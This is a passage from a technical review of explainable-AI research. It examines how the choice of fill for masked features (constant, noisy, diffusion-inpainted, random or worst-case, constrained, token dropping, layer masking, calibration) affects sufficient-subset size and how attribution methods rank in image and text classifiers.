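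According to their two propositions on linear models, described above, a zero fill favours ranking features by β_i x_i, and added noise favours ranking them by β_i alone. Integrated gradients, RISE, occlusion (which removes one feature at a time) and gradient × input produce the first ranking. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, produce the second. Picard and colleagues extend both results to insertion.

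The proof for noise has the order reversed. It removes the largest weights first, but the noise lies between 0 and 1, so it changes the output by β_i/2 on average and raises it most where the weights are largest. With weights of 3 and 1, the total change after each step is 1.5 and then 2 if the larger weight is removed first, but 0.5 and then 2 if the smaller one is, so removing the smaller one first gives the lower score. The proof's order would be right if the noise were negative on average. The main conclusion still holds, because the two fills favour different rankings even with the order corrected.

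To find out why insertion looked stable, Picard and colleagues measured how unnatural each masked image was to the classifier by computing the distance between the network's internal representation of it and that of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were out of distribution by this measure, while most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill, so methods score well if they make the input recognisable again in the fewest steps, and the same methods tend to score best with every fill.

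This finding matters for sufficient subsets because they lie on the same path. Using constant fills on ImageNet photographs, Chanchal and colleagues found subsets that covered between about 2% and 22% of the image, which places them near the start of the insertion curve, where the images look unnatural. Stable rankings of methods don't guarantee stable sizes there either. In the same measurements, changing the constant doubled the subset size for ResNet-50.

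A good fill should remove information and keep the image natural. Picard and colleagues measured removal by how far the classifier's raw class scores fell, and naturalness by the nearest-neighbour distance. Among the existing fills, those that removed more information produced less natural images, and none did well on both measures.

They then designed a fill for each model. An image consists of wave patterns, each with a strength r and a position φ. Their method fixes the strengths at the average for the dataset and adjusts the positions to minimise

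‖f_ℓ(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}))‖²,

where F⁻¹ turns the wave patterns back into an image and f_ℓ is the network up to its second-to-last layer. If the minimum is zero, the last layer receives no signal and its output depends only on its built-in constants. The resulting images differed greatly across nine models, which suggests that no single picture is empty for all of them. For the models tested, this fill gave a better balance than the existing ones.

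Part of that success follows from the design. For an image with no activity in the second-to-last layer, the distance to the training data in that layer is at most the distance to the training image with the weakest activity, so the optimisation comes close to targeting the naturalness score directly. The guarantee of neutrality applies only to the complete fill image, not to what remains once kept pixels interrupt the pattern. Picard and colleagues did not use the fill to measure sufficient subsets, so its effect on their size remains unknown.

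### Does a high score mean a good fill?

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, judge fills by a different measure, the R-OMS score. They remove patches in random order and average the probability of the original class over the course of the removal. A high score means that the classifier can still use what remains of the original image, and they treat this as a sign of a reliable fill.

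Fills from a diffusion model, which generates images by refining noise step by step, scored highest. Patches from random training photographs scored low because, although each patch was natural, they did not match the rest of the image. The choice of fill had the largest effect, typically moving the score by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the shape of the patches. Simple colours scored higher with a few large patches, while inpainting scored higher with many small ones, which are easier to complete from their surroundings.

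A high R-OMS score is hard to interpret for sufficiency. It means that randomly chosen pixels reach a given threshold τ sooner, so explanations made of random pixels are smaller. This could happen because the fill disturbs the classifier less, or because the generator has redrawn the missing object. Picard and colleagues would count redrawing the object as a failure to remove information, but it also raises the score.

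One result from Blücher and colleagues helps to separate the two. A ViT can process an image with some patches left out, so it needs no fill. Its scores with missing patches closely matched its scores with diffusion fills, and its internal activity was similar. This is good evidence that diffusion fills add little when the kept patches are a random sample of the image. The evidence is weaker for a sufficient subset that keeps 5% of the pixels in one place, because the generator then has to fill in nearly the whole scene.

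They also proposed a way to make the tests more consistent. Using 100 photographs, they ranked attribution methods under 40 combinations of fill, patch number and model. Removing the most important features first gave 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first gave 23. They then took the area under the class-probability curve for least-important-first removal and subtracted the area for most-important-first removal, a measure they call the symmetric relevance gain. This gave only 7 rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The subtraction works because a fill that keeps the class probability high tends to raise both curves.

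Picard and colleagues tested this measure with 10 fills and 12 attribution methods and found that the rankings still depended on the fill. They attribute the difference from the earlier result to its choice of fills, none of which removes information very thoroughly. Comparing more methods also leaves more room for rankings to disagree, so the two results are compatible. Either way, the remedy can't be applied to explanation size, because a sufficient subset corresponds to a single point on one curve, and there is no second curve to cancel the effect of the fill.

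### Diffusion models as fills

More recent studies use diffusion models that take text prompts. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, remove the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest and have Stable Diffusion paint the classifier's second choice in their place. The method passes only if the classifier then switches to that class, which excludes unrelated answers such as "jigsaw puzzle", which grey patches often cause. In their experiments, deletion, blur and average colours often failed to separate real attribution methods from random rankings, while the inpainting test separated them clearly and agreed better with human preferences.

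Cohen and colleagues had to exclude classes that Stable Diffusion could not draw, and they worked with patches because the generator handles scattered single pixels badly. They never replaced more than half of the image, because beyond that point the generator often adds another object of the requested class. Most sufficient subsets keep far less than half of the image, so a search for them would take place almost entirely in the range that Cohen and colleagues avoided. A new object in the filled area could change the top class even if the kept pixels showed the whole original object, and the measured subset would then grow.

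In medicine, *IBO* (2024) also uses a diffusion model to fill hidden regions in microscope images of tissue, aiming to keep the images in distribution. Tissue classifiers depend on fine local texture, so every measurement also depends on how the generator models ordinary tissue.

Researchers can check a measurement by repeating it with a different generator. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) did this when comparing how people and vision-language models, which answer in text about images, describe a scene after an object has been removed. The main experiments removed objects with Nano Banana 2, a diffusion-based model. A repeat with a different type of inpainter still showed the gap between people and models, although the inpainter left visible flaws in some images. The paper also warns that a generator may alter parts of the image outside the region it was meant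 to fill. In a test of sufficiency, such changes would violate the definition, because the kept pixels would no longer have their original values. Copying the original pixels back over the generated image fixes this but may leave a visible seam around them.

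## Random and worst-case fills

A subset that keeps the class with one fill may lose it with another, so some researchers test each subset against many fills. They either draw fills at random and require nearly all of them to keep the class, or require every fill in a certain range to keep it. In some experiments, both standards have given much smaller subsets than a single zero fill, even though they sound stricter. This is probably because the random and worst-case fills all lay close to the original image.

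### Sufficiency over many fills

Let D be a probability distribution over fills and δ a small failure rate, such as 0.05. A subset S is sufficient for random fills if

Pr_{z∼D}[(x_S; z) has the same top class as x] ≥ 1 − δ.

Let R be a set of allowed fills. S is sufficient in the worst case if (x_S; z) has the same top class as x for every z in R. Researchers who use logic to explain classifiers call a minimal subset of this kind an abductive explanation.

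R can be wide or narrow. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) lets a removed feature take any value between its lowest and highest possible values. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small region around the original input, such as one where no feature changes by more than ε. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.12, a removed white pixel can darken only to 0.88, so people could still recognise the picture even if S were empty.

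Passing a test with random fills does not prove worst-case sufficiency. Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a neural additive model of credit risk. Random samples can miss a value of one feature that lowers the score enough to reverse a positive decision, so a user who relies on them might wrongly conclude that fixing another feature guarantees that decision.

### When one standard must give larger subsets

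A subset that is sufficient for every fill in R is also sufficient for any particular fill z₀ in R, so the smallest worst-case subset has at least as many features as the smallest subset for z₀. By the same reasoning, widening R cannot make the smallest worst-case subset smaller. If D produces only fills from R, a worst-case subset is sufficient with probability 1 for a fill drawn from D, so the smallest subset for random fills is no larger than the smallest worst-case subset.

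This ordering requires z₀ to be in R. A region of radius 0.12 around a photograph excludes the zero fill if any pixel differs from zero by more than 0.12, and the proof then doesn't show which subset is larger. The linear classifier from the section on constant fills (weights 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, constant −4, every feature 1) is an example.

| Fills for the removed features | Size of the smallest sufficient subset |
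|---|---|
| Every value within 0.12 of the original | 0 |
| 0 or 1 with equal probability, drawn independently, δ = 0.1 | 1 |
| Zero | 2 |
| Every value from 0 to 1 | 2 |
| Every value from −0.5 to 1 | 3 |

With ε = 0.12, changing all five features lowers the score by at most 0.12 × 8 = 0.96, from 4 to 3.04, so the answer stays "yes" even when no features are kept. With the random fills, keeping only the first feature preserves the "yes" unless the other four are all filled with 0, which happens one time in 16. With the zero fill, two features must be kept because setting features to 0 can lower the score far more than changes within the small region can.

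In a linear model, the same fill is the worst for every subset S. It gives each removed feature its lowest allowed value if the feature's weight is positive and its highest if the weight is negative. In a neural network, the worst fill can change with S, so no constant fill can replace the whole range of allowed values.

Worst-case sufficiency also prevents what happened with the ladybug photograph, where restoring original pixels made a sufficient subset insufficient, as long as R limits each feature separately and includes its original value. Adding a feature to S is then the same as filling it with its original value, and the worst-case test of S already covers that fill. So if removing any single feature from a worst-case sufficient subset makes it insufficient, the subset contains no smaller sufficient subset.

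### Training networks to give their own sufficient subsets

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* compares zero, random and worst-case fills with a method called sufficient subset training. The network gets a second output, which assigns each input feature a number between 0 and 1, and the features with at least 0.5 form S. During training, each input goes through the network twice:

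1. The network receives the complete input and produces a class and the feature numbers.
2. The training program fills every position outside S and sends the masked input through the same network, which should give the same class again.

Training minimises a sum of three losses,

L = L_pred + λ·L_faith + ξ·L_card.

L_pred is the usual penalty for giving the true class a low probability in the first pass. L_faith applies the same penalty in the second pass, but its target is the class the network predicted in the first pass. L_card is the sum of the feature numbers, so a larger ξ favours smaller subsets. For worst-case fills, the program starts from a random fill within ε of the image and takes ten small steps in the direction that most damages the prediction.

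On MNIST, the network trained with a zero fill kept 23.69% of the image on average, or about 186 of 784 pixels. The network trained with worst-case fills within ε = 0.12 kept 1.42%, or about 11 pixels. The network trained with uniform random fills, which also stayed in a limited region, kept 0.65%, or about 5 pixels.

Each figure comes from a different network, trained to classify its own kind of masked input, so the figures don't show how the smallest subset for any one network changes with the fill. The networks also differed slightly in accuracy. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy was 1.26 points lower with zeros, 0.15 points higher with worst-case fills and 0.36 points higher with random fills.

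The researchers suggest that a fixed fill pushes inputs further out of distribution than the other fills do. A simpler explanation is that zeros erase the digit's strokes, while a change of 0.12 leaves them almost intact.

### Testing the same subsets with other fills

A cleaner comparison holds the subsets fixed and changes only the fill. The study did this for its own subsets and for those that three search methods found on ordinarily trained networks. The three methods were SIS; Anchors, which looks for a rule that holds for most random changes to the other features; and the gradient search of Fong and Vedaldi. The table shows how often the MNIST subsets kept the predicted class.

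| Source of the subsets | Mean size | Worst case, ε = 0.12 | Random fills | Zero fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | 2.35% | 98.08% | 90.72% | 46.1% |
| Anchors | 8.98% | 97.51% | 91.06% | 16.06% |
| Gradient search | 40.36% | 97.56% | 94.11% | 16.72% |
| Trained with worst-case fills | 1.42% | 99.28% | 99.32% | 11.82% |
| Trained with random fills | 0.65% | 98.85% | 99.11% | 8.16% |
| Trained with a zero fill | 23.69% | 98.91% | 98.38% | 96.52% |

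The SIS subsets passed 98.08% of the worst-case tests but only 46.1% of the tests with zeros. Subsets from the networks trained with worst-case or random fills did no better than random guessing among the ten digits when tested with zeros. The large subsets from zero-fill training passed all three kinds of test.

High survival in the worst-case test is weak evidence that the classification depends on the kept pixels. The three search methods kept between 2% and 40% of the pixels, yet their survival rates differed by less than one point. If the classification depended on those pixels, such a large difference in subset size should affect survival. Most likely the classifier still recognises the digit from the pixels outside S, which are barely altered.

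A subset that survives every fill in a region also survives random fills from that region, so subsets should survive random fills at least as often as worst-case fills. For all three search methods, they survive random fills less often. Either the random fills ranged more widely than the worst-case ones, or the ten-step attack missed harmful fills. Because an attack can miss harmful fills, it can prove only that a subset is insufficient.

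### How far the trained sizes can be trusted

For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the mean subset sizes were 50.8% with zeros and 12.99% with worst-case fills within 0.12. Random fills gave 9.40% when drawn from the same narrow range and 50.75% when drawn from the full range of pixel values. This suggests that how far the fill is from the image matters more than whether the fill is fixed. However, the subsets for full-range random fills kept the class in only 15.95% of cases, so most of them were not sufficient.

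Sizes near 50% are also suspect because training may never have shrunk the subset. When the researchers reduced ξ almost to zero on MNIST, the mean size settled at 50%. They believe the feature numbers then hardly move from their random starting values, about half of which lie above the 0.5 cut-off.

Training also adds a lot of noise. In a fixed network, a larger ε can never make the smallest worst-case subset smaller, but in the retrained CIFAR-10 networks the mean size fell from 10.2% at ε = 0.01 to 0.91% at 0.05, and from 25.49% at 0.2 to 17.48% at 0.25. Changing only the step size of the attack, with ε at 0.12, moved the mean size between 7.2% and 19.7%. The gap between 12.99% and 9.40% is well within this variation. The gap on MNIST between 23.69% and 1.42% is much larger, and it is supported by how poorly the small subsets survived when the other features were set to zero.

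The method also produced small subsets on ImageNet. With worst-case fills, the mean size was 0.46%, but 19% of these subsets failed the attack, and the network lost 4.7 points of accuracy.

For text, the researchers trained BERT on film reviews from IMDB and on sentence pairs from SNLI, where the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They replaced removed words with either BERT's mask token or random words. Random words gave larger subsets: 49.7% against 28.96% on IMDB, and 53.69% against 39% on SNLI. According to the researchers, this is because random words can push the prediction towards another class, which makes the test harder than with a neutral token.

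That is plausible, but the comparison is not a fair test of it. The chosen weight ξ on subset size was one tenth as large for random words as for the mask token, and both random-word figures are close to the suspicious 50%. In ordinarily trained models, SIS kept 22.57% of the text in IMDB reviews, and its subsets still preserved the prediction 88.97% of the time when random words replaced the rest. The trained subsets, which were twice the size, did so 95.67% of the time.

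Testing each subset with the fill it was not trained with supports the explanation only on SNLI. There, subsets trained with random words kept the class in 93.12% of tests with the mask token, while subsets trained with the mask token kept it in only 44.81% of tests with random words. On IMDB the two rates were almost equal, at 77.7% and 75.7%.

Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025) have since used the random-fill version in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* to explain predictions of the next step in loan applications and IT support cases. Predictive performance did not drop, and the subsets remained sufficient under random fills more often than those from Anchors.

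### Proving that every fill works

Proving worst-case sufficiency requires a verifier, a program that can prove that no input in a given region changes the class. The standard search starts with all features in S and tries to free them one at a time, keeping a feature whenever the verifier can't confirm that the features left in S are enough. Features already freed must stay free during later tests, because changing two features together can change the class even if changing either one alone does not. This can happen when the class depends on having either a or b.

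Finding the smallest subset is much harder. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* proves that the problem is NP-complete for a neural network and one fixed fill. With worst-case fills, even checking one candidate means ruling out every harmful fill, so the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Guaranteeing a rough approximation of the smallest size is also intractable with either kind of fill.

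Neural additive models avoid this difficulty because each feature contributes to the score separately. Bassan and colleagues compute how far each feature could lower the score within the allowed region, then sort the features by this drop. The smallest sufficient subset consists of the features with the largest drops, as in the linear case, and a binary search finds how many are necessary.

For ordinary networks, Boumazouza and colleagues replace the exact calculation with linear bounds. Let A be the set of features to free. For each rival class i, they compute an upper bound u_i on its lead over the predicted class at the original input, which is negative if the bound is tight enough. They also compute c_ij, the most that changing feature j can add to the bound. All the features in A can change at once if

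u_i + Σ_{j∈A} c_ij ≤ 0 for every rival class i.

The program frees as many features as this budget allows, then shrinks the region and computes tighter bounds. This produced the first such explanations for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a network too large for exact methods. The guarantee is sound, but loose bounds overstate the effect of changes, so the subset may include features that an exact verifier would free. The measured size therefore depends on the verifier as well as the classifier and the fills.

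### Impossible inputs

If R covers the full range of every feature, it includes combinations that never occur, such as a husband who has never married. A single such combination disqualifies a subset if it changes the decision, and the search must then keep another feature to rule that combination out.

In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2021) remove such inputs from the test. They use a logical formula to specify which inputs are possible, and call S sufficient if every possible input that agrees with x on S has the same class as x. This narrows R, so by the ordering proved above, the smallest sufficient subset cannot get larger.

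One example is a classifier that selects graduates for job interviews by the courses they took. It selects a student who took probability and artificial intelligence, but neither logic nor knowledge representation. If prerequisites are ignored, the explanation has three parts: the student took probability, took artificial intelligence and did not take logic. But students must take probability before artificial intelligence, so the first part is redundant and the explanation shrinks to the other two. In the extreme case, a classifier requires all n features and the first never occurs without the rest, so the explanation shrinks from n features to one.

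Gorji and Rubin also studied a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from head injuries. Age appears in the data as seven yes-or-no variables, one per age group. Without constraints, the explanation for one patient had four conditions, two of which were that the patient was not in the sixth or seventh age group. With the constraint that each patient belongs to exactly one group, "in the first age group" could replace both, leaving three conditions. But the shorter explanation is less general, because it covers one age group instead of five.

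If the test counts impossible inputs as members of the opposite class instead of ignoring them, the explanation for the same patient must include the patient's category on every scale and rule out all the other categories.

### Learning what is possible from data

Writing such formulas by hand is practical for course requirements but not for most datasets. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) extracts if-then rules from the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married", and excludes inputs that break them. It computes explanations for decision lists (ordered if-then rules), boosted trees (sums of small decision trees) and binarised neural networks (simplified for logical analysis). The table gives the average number of features in the smallest explanations before and after adding the rules.

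| Dataset | Decision list | Boosted trees | Binarised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 7.46 → 3.65 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 5.65 → 3.74 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
| Lending (loans) | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |
| Recidivism (reoffending) | 9.51 → 5.58 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |

The models did not change, so the difference comes entirely from the range of fills. For the binarised network on the income data, 60% of the original explanation served only to exclude inputs that are impossible under the rules.

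The rules also change which heuristic explanations count as correct. For the binarised networks, Yu and colleagues judged 58.89% of SHAP's explanations correct without the rules and 95.0% with them. (SHAP scores features with a formula from game theory.) For Anchors, the share rose from 6.57% to 70.1%. Many of the apparent failures came from inputs that the rules exclude.

One weakness of the shorter explanations is that their guarantee depends on the rules being correct. On held-out data the average rule was about 99% accurate, but there were roughly 2,000 rules per dataset. If an explanation relies on five rules that each fail for 1% of inputs, up to 5% of real inputs could fall outside its guarantee. Yu and colleagues therefore list the rules behind each explanation so that users can check them.

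The other weakness is that a kept feature may merely predict the features that the classifier uses. This also affects the average over plausible completions. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the classifier answers "yes" if at least two of a, b and c are 1, and the input has a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0. Without background knowledge, the only minimal explanation is {a, b}. If a and b are always 1 when c is 0, then {c} is also sufficient, even though c = 0 counts against "yes".

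### The cost of realistic fills

Nobody can write a short list of rules for what makes a photograph realistic. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, consider a detector π that outputs 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for all others. S is then sufficient if, for every fill z,

π(x_S; z) = 1 implies f(x_S; z) = f(x),

where f gives the class. They prove that a detector can make the search far harder. Finding the smallest sufficient subset of a linear classifier takes polynomial time without a detector, but is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the detector is a neural network. The search must now reason about the detector, which may be much more complex than the classifier.

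For a classifier that is itself a neural network, the complexity class stays the same, because the problem is already Σ₂ᵖ-complete and one network can combine the classifier and the detector. Gorji and Rubin's published paper, *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints* (2022), shows that constraints add at most polynomial computation if the chosen logical language can combine them efficiently with the classifier. These are worst-case results. In practice, Yu and colleagues' rules cut the average time per explanation from 196 to 152 milliseconds for binarised networks and left it almost unchanged for boosted trees.

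The greater obstacle for photographs is obtaining the detector, π. Amir and colleagues point out that recognising realistic inputs is often harder than the original classification, and they treat π as an approximation. If π accepts unrealistic images, the subset can be too large because it keeps unnecessary pixels. If π rejects realistic images, the subset can be too small, and real photographs may then share all its pixels but belong to another class.

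## How image classifiers respond to masked images, and how this can be corrected

Because realistic inputs are hard to define for photographs, most searches for sufficient subsets show a frozen classifier images with grey or black holes. These holes bias the classifier toward particular answers. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) divided photographs into 196 square patches and blacked out a random half of the patches. A ResNet-50, a convolutional network, then gave a few unrelated answers, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", far more often than before. They used the term missingness bias for systematic shifts in predictions that are caused by the fill rather than by the loss of information.

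### Measuring the drift

Let p_c be the share of complete images that the classifier assigns to class c, and q_c the share after masking. The usual measure of missingness bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of frequencies,

bias = Σ_c q_c log(q_c / p_c),

which is zero when masking leaves the frequencies unchanged. If a classifier calls half of all complete scans "healthy" and 80% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.19. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use this formula. Jain and colleagues report the entropy of the masked frequencies, −Σ q_c log q_c. When all K classes are equally common among the clean predictions, the bias is log K minus this entropy, so the two measures are equivalent.

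Comparing class frequencies can hide errors. If masking made the classifier label every frog a toad and an equal number of toads frogs, the bias would be zero. The bias also reflects more than the effect of the fill. When a constant fill covers the whole image, all images become identical and the classifier assigns them all to one class c, so the bias is −log p_c, however neutral the fill. Even an ideal classifier would always predict the most common class if it had no evidence. Some of the bias measured at the high masking rates where sufficient subsets are found is therefore an ordinary result of missing information.

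### How the drift changes explanation size

Suppose a classifier of brain scans needs four points of evidence to choose either "tumour" or "healthy", and each informative patch supplies one point. Without drift, both explanations have four patches. If a black fill favours "healthy" by two points, the explanation of "healthy" shrinks to two patches and that of "tumour" grows to six. Recognising a tumour then seems to take three times as much of the scan as recognising a healthy brain, although the classifier needs the same amount of evidence for both. Explanation sizes are just as hard to compare between two architectures with different drifts.

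Sridhar and colleagues show a real case of this kind. Their vision transformer (ViT) detected a tumour in a complete scan, but classified the scan as "healthy" when black squares covered irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. The drift can also depend on the colour of the fill. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) found that a black fill often changed the prediction from "prairie grouse" to "black grouse". A search with a black fill would probably have to restore extra pixels to rule out the darker bird.

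The arrangement of the masked patches also affects the classifier's output. The class entropy of a ResNet-50 averaged 2.57 over all masking levels when Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out patches at random, and 4.57 when they removed the most important patches first. They explain that scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword, while important patches tend to lie together. A search that removes features one by one may go from scattered holes to a small region of kept pixels, so a bias measured on random masks cannot be used to correct explanation size.

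Jain and colleagues also ran Fong and Vedaldi's gradient search on a ResNet-50 with a black fill. Removing the patches it selected changed the network's predictions no faster than removing random ones. Because the test used the same network and the same fill, it can't show whether the selected patches were poor choices or the bias hid the difference.

These experiments tracked class frequencies and changed predictions but did not measure sufficient subsets. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) measured them for 13 networks of similar size and accuracy in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*. They divided each photograph into 49 patches, replaced removed patches with blurred versions, and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept 90% of the original confidence. The average set size ranged from 5.50 to 8.77 patches across the networks, or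 11% to 18% of the image.

These sizes depended on training as well as architecture. An older ResNet-50 needed 7.28 patches, while three variants with newer training methods needed 5.94 to 6.37. The transformer DeiT-S needed 7.72 patches after ordinary training and 5.77 after learning to imitate a convolutional network.

A network that handles missing patches well does not necessarily have small sufficient subsets. Transformers keep their predictions much better than convolutional networks when patches are missing, yet those that had not learned from a convolutional network needed 7.49 to 8.77 patches, more than any of the newer ResNets. This suggests that missingness bias is not the main influence on subset size. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these transformers build up confidence from many parts of an image, whereas convolutional networks need only one of several small combinations.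 They trace much of the difference to the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. The blurred fill may also have helped the convolutional networks, since Jain and colleagues found that blur reduces missingness bias, though it leaks information about the removed regions.

### Dropping tokens in vision transformers

Every correction supplies a new rule for classifying incomplete images. The rule is more likely to still describe the original model if it gives the same answers as that model on complete images and uses the same weights.

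A vision transformer (ViT) can process an image with missing patches without filling them in. It turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers use self-attention, in which every token collects information from the others, and they accept any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues removed the tokens of missing patches before the first of these layers and kept the original positions of the remaining tokens.

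One study compared a small ViT with 22 million parameters and a ResNet-50 with 26 million on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. With a quarter of the image missing, the ResNet's new predictions were mostly unrelated to its original ones. The ViT's predictions often stayed the same or changed to a related class, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm, and they remained spread almost evenly across the classes.

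Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations with eight fill colours and compared the most important patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The ResNet's explanations agreed little more than random selections did, while the ViT's were identical because its calculation used no fill colour.

Dropping tokens accounts for only part of this advantage. A ViT with blacked-out patches already showed much less bias than the ResNet, and dropping the tokens reduced it further. An input of ten tokens is also out of distribution for a ViT trained only on inputs of 196. Jain and colleagues tested whether this matters by training another ViT with half of the tokens missing. It behaved much like the original, which is good evidence that the original can handle missing tokens, at least on ImageNet.

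*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) treats token dropping as free of missingness bias and shows masked images that ViTs classify correctly but a ResNet-50 does not. Results from medicine suggest more caution. When Sridhar and colleagues made a ViT for chest X-rays ignore the missing patches, its bias fell only from 0.170 to 0.150. Some of the remaining bias may be the ordinary effect of lost evidence, which the formula includes. For a tree-based model of breast cancer data, using the model's built-in support for missing values raised the bias from 0.102 to 0.213.

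The main drawback for sufficient subsets is coarse resolution. One token covers 256 pixels, or 0.5% of a standard photograph, so a subset that covers 2% of the image has only about four tokens. Jain and colleagues drop a token if any of its pixels is missing, so a subset of scattered single pixels would disappear completely. They did not measure subset sizes, but a search over tokens would be simple to run.

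### Layer masking in convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small filters over a complete grid, so it cannot skip a patch. Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking to come as close to skipping as possible. The mask travels through the network with the image, and each filtering layer works in four steps:

1. Set the removed cells to zero.
2. Fill the cells just outside the kept region with the average of their known neighbours, and repeat until this border is as wide as the filter. Balasubramanian and Feizi call this neighbour padding.
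3. Apply the filter as usual.
4. Update the mask, so that an output cell counts as kept if at least one of its inputs was kept.

Near the end, where the network normally averages over the whole grid, it averages over the kept cells only.

The table shows how often the top class stayed the same when random patches were missing, averaged over all masking levels.

| Network | Black fill | Grey fill | Layer masking |
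|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.3% | 25.3% | 60.8% |
| ResNet-50 trained with grey patches | 67.1% | 74.6% | 62.2% |
| EfficientNet | 26.1% | 68.6% | 58.1% |
| MobileNet-v3 | 27.8% | 63.3% | 61.9% |

For the ordinary ResNet-50, layer masking was far better than either fill colour. A plain grey fill worked best for the other three networks, which had been trained on images with grey patches. The least disruptive removal method thus depends on how a model was trained, which studies of explanation size often leave out.

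Most of layer masking's advantage over a grey fill comes from neighbour padding. The ResNet-50 kept its answer in 59.1% of cases with full layer masking, 47.5% with zeros in place of the padding, and 46.4% with a grey fill, averaged over several patch shapes and removal orders. Layer masking therefore still relies on a fill, but the network recomputes it at every layer from the kept region alone, so no information about the removed pixels can leak through it.

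The padding could still affect explanation size. The first filter of a ResNet-50 is seven pixels wide, so the padding would join kept pixels that are several pixels apart and turn a scattered subset into a smooth, coarse picture. That picture might be easier to recognise than the same pixels on grey, in which case a smaller subset would be sufficient.

Layer masking uses the original weights and reproduces the original answer when nothing is missing. It needs no training, but someone must write a masked version of each type of layer, which requires full access to the network. Balasubramanian and Feizi evaluated it with accuracy, class frequencies and LIME rankings. Removing the 20 patches that LIME ranked highest cut accuracy to 33.4% when LIME had used layer masking, and to 60.9% when it had replaced missing patches with grey. The larger drop is evidence that layer masking produces better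 rankings, but this test does not measure sufficient subsets.

### Training on masked images

A classifier can also be trained on masked images, so that masking no longer produces inputs unlike its training data. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs with half of the patches blacked out. Masking then changed its predictions much less often, and removal tests could distinguish its LIME explanations from random ones. Training took about 20 hours on four graphics processors.

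Retraining fails both checks because it changes the network's weights and may change its answers even on complete images. Balasubramanian and Feizi call the retrained network only a surrogate for the original, and add that retraining may be infeasible when the masks vary greatly in shape.

The masking rate during training is another difficulty. A network trained only on images with half of their patches visible has never seen images with just 5% visible, which is where many searches end. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) similarly object in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that training with arbitrary masks leaves open which features to hide and how many. Their sufficient subset training, described earlier, learns the mask instead, but it also produces a new network, so the sizes measured with it don't directly describe an existing classifier.

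### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and correct its raw class scores, called logits. For a masked input with logits z, their method, MCal, computes

R(z) = Wz + b,

where W is a matrix and b a list of constants. They fit both on pairs of complete and masked images, so that the corrected output for the masked image matches the class that the frozen classifier gave the complete one. They recommend a separate W and b for each masking rate, because the bias changes with the share of missing features.

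On chest X-rays, MCal lowered the bias from 0.170 to 0.009, compared with 0.027 for retraining and 0.097 for using the average colour instead of black. Retraining did best on brain scans. Fitting MCal took at most five seconds in the timed experiments, and there is always a best solution that standard training can find. W and b contain 20 numbers for four classes but about a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting when there are many classes.

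The correction can change which subsets are sufficient. Let a scan's score be its "tumour" logit minus its "healthy" logit, so the original classifier answers "tumour" when the score is above zero. Suppose that with three quarters of the patches missing, tumour scans typically score −1 and healthy scans −3. The original classifier would call them all healthy. MCal would keep the original network's scores but move the boundary to about −2. A tumour subset that scores −1.5 would then become sufficient, even though the original classifier calls it healthy. Explanations of "tumour" would shrink and explanations of "healthy" would grow, which is the right direction if the fill caused the drift.

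If each rate has its own correction, restoring one patch can also switch the search to a different W and b. A sufficient subset may then become insufficient for a reason unrelated to the patch.

Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that MCal "fundamentally alters" the classifier. The altered classifier keeps the original weights but may classify some complete images differently, although its overall accuracy remained comparable. They tested explanations by measuring how much confidence the classifier lost when it received only the top-ranked features. MCal reduced this loss on brain scans. Some of this improvement follows from MCal's training, which teaches it to recover the original answer from masked images. Sridhar and colleagues did not measure the smallest sufficient subsets of features.

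ReCalX, a milder correction, divides all logits by a number called the temperature, which cannot change the predicted class. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) propose it in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*. They fit a separate temperature for each range of masking rates so that the model's probabilities match its actual accuracy on masked images. The fitting needed only 200 validation samples per dataset, with ten masked versions of each at every masking level.

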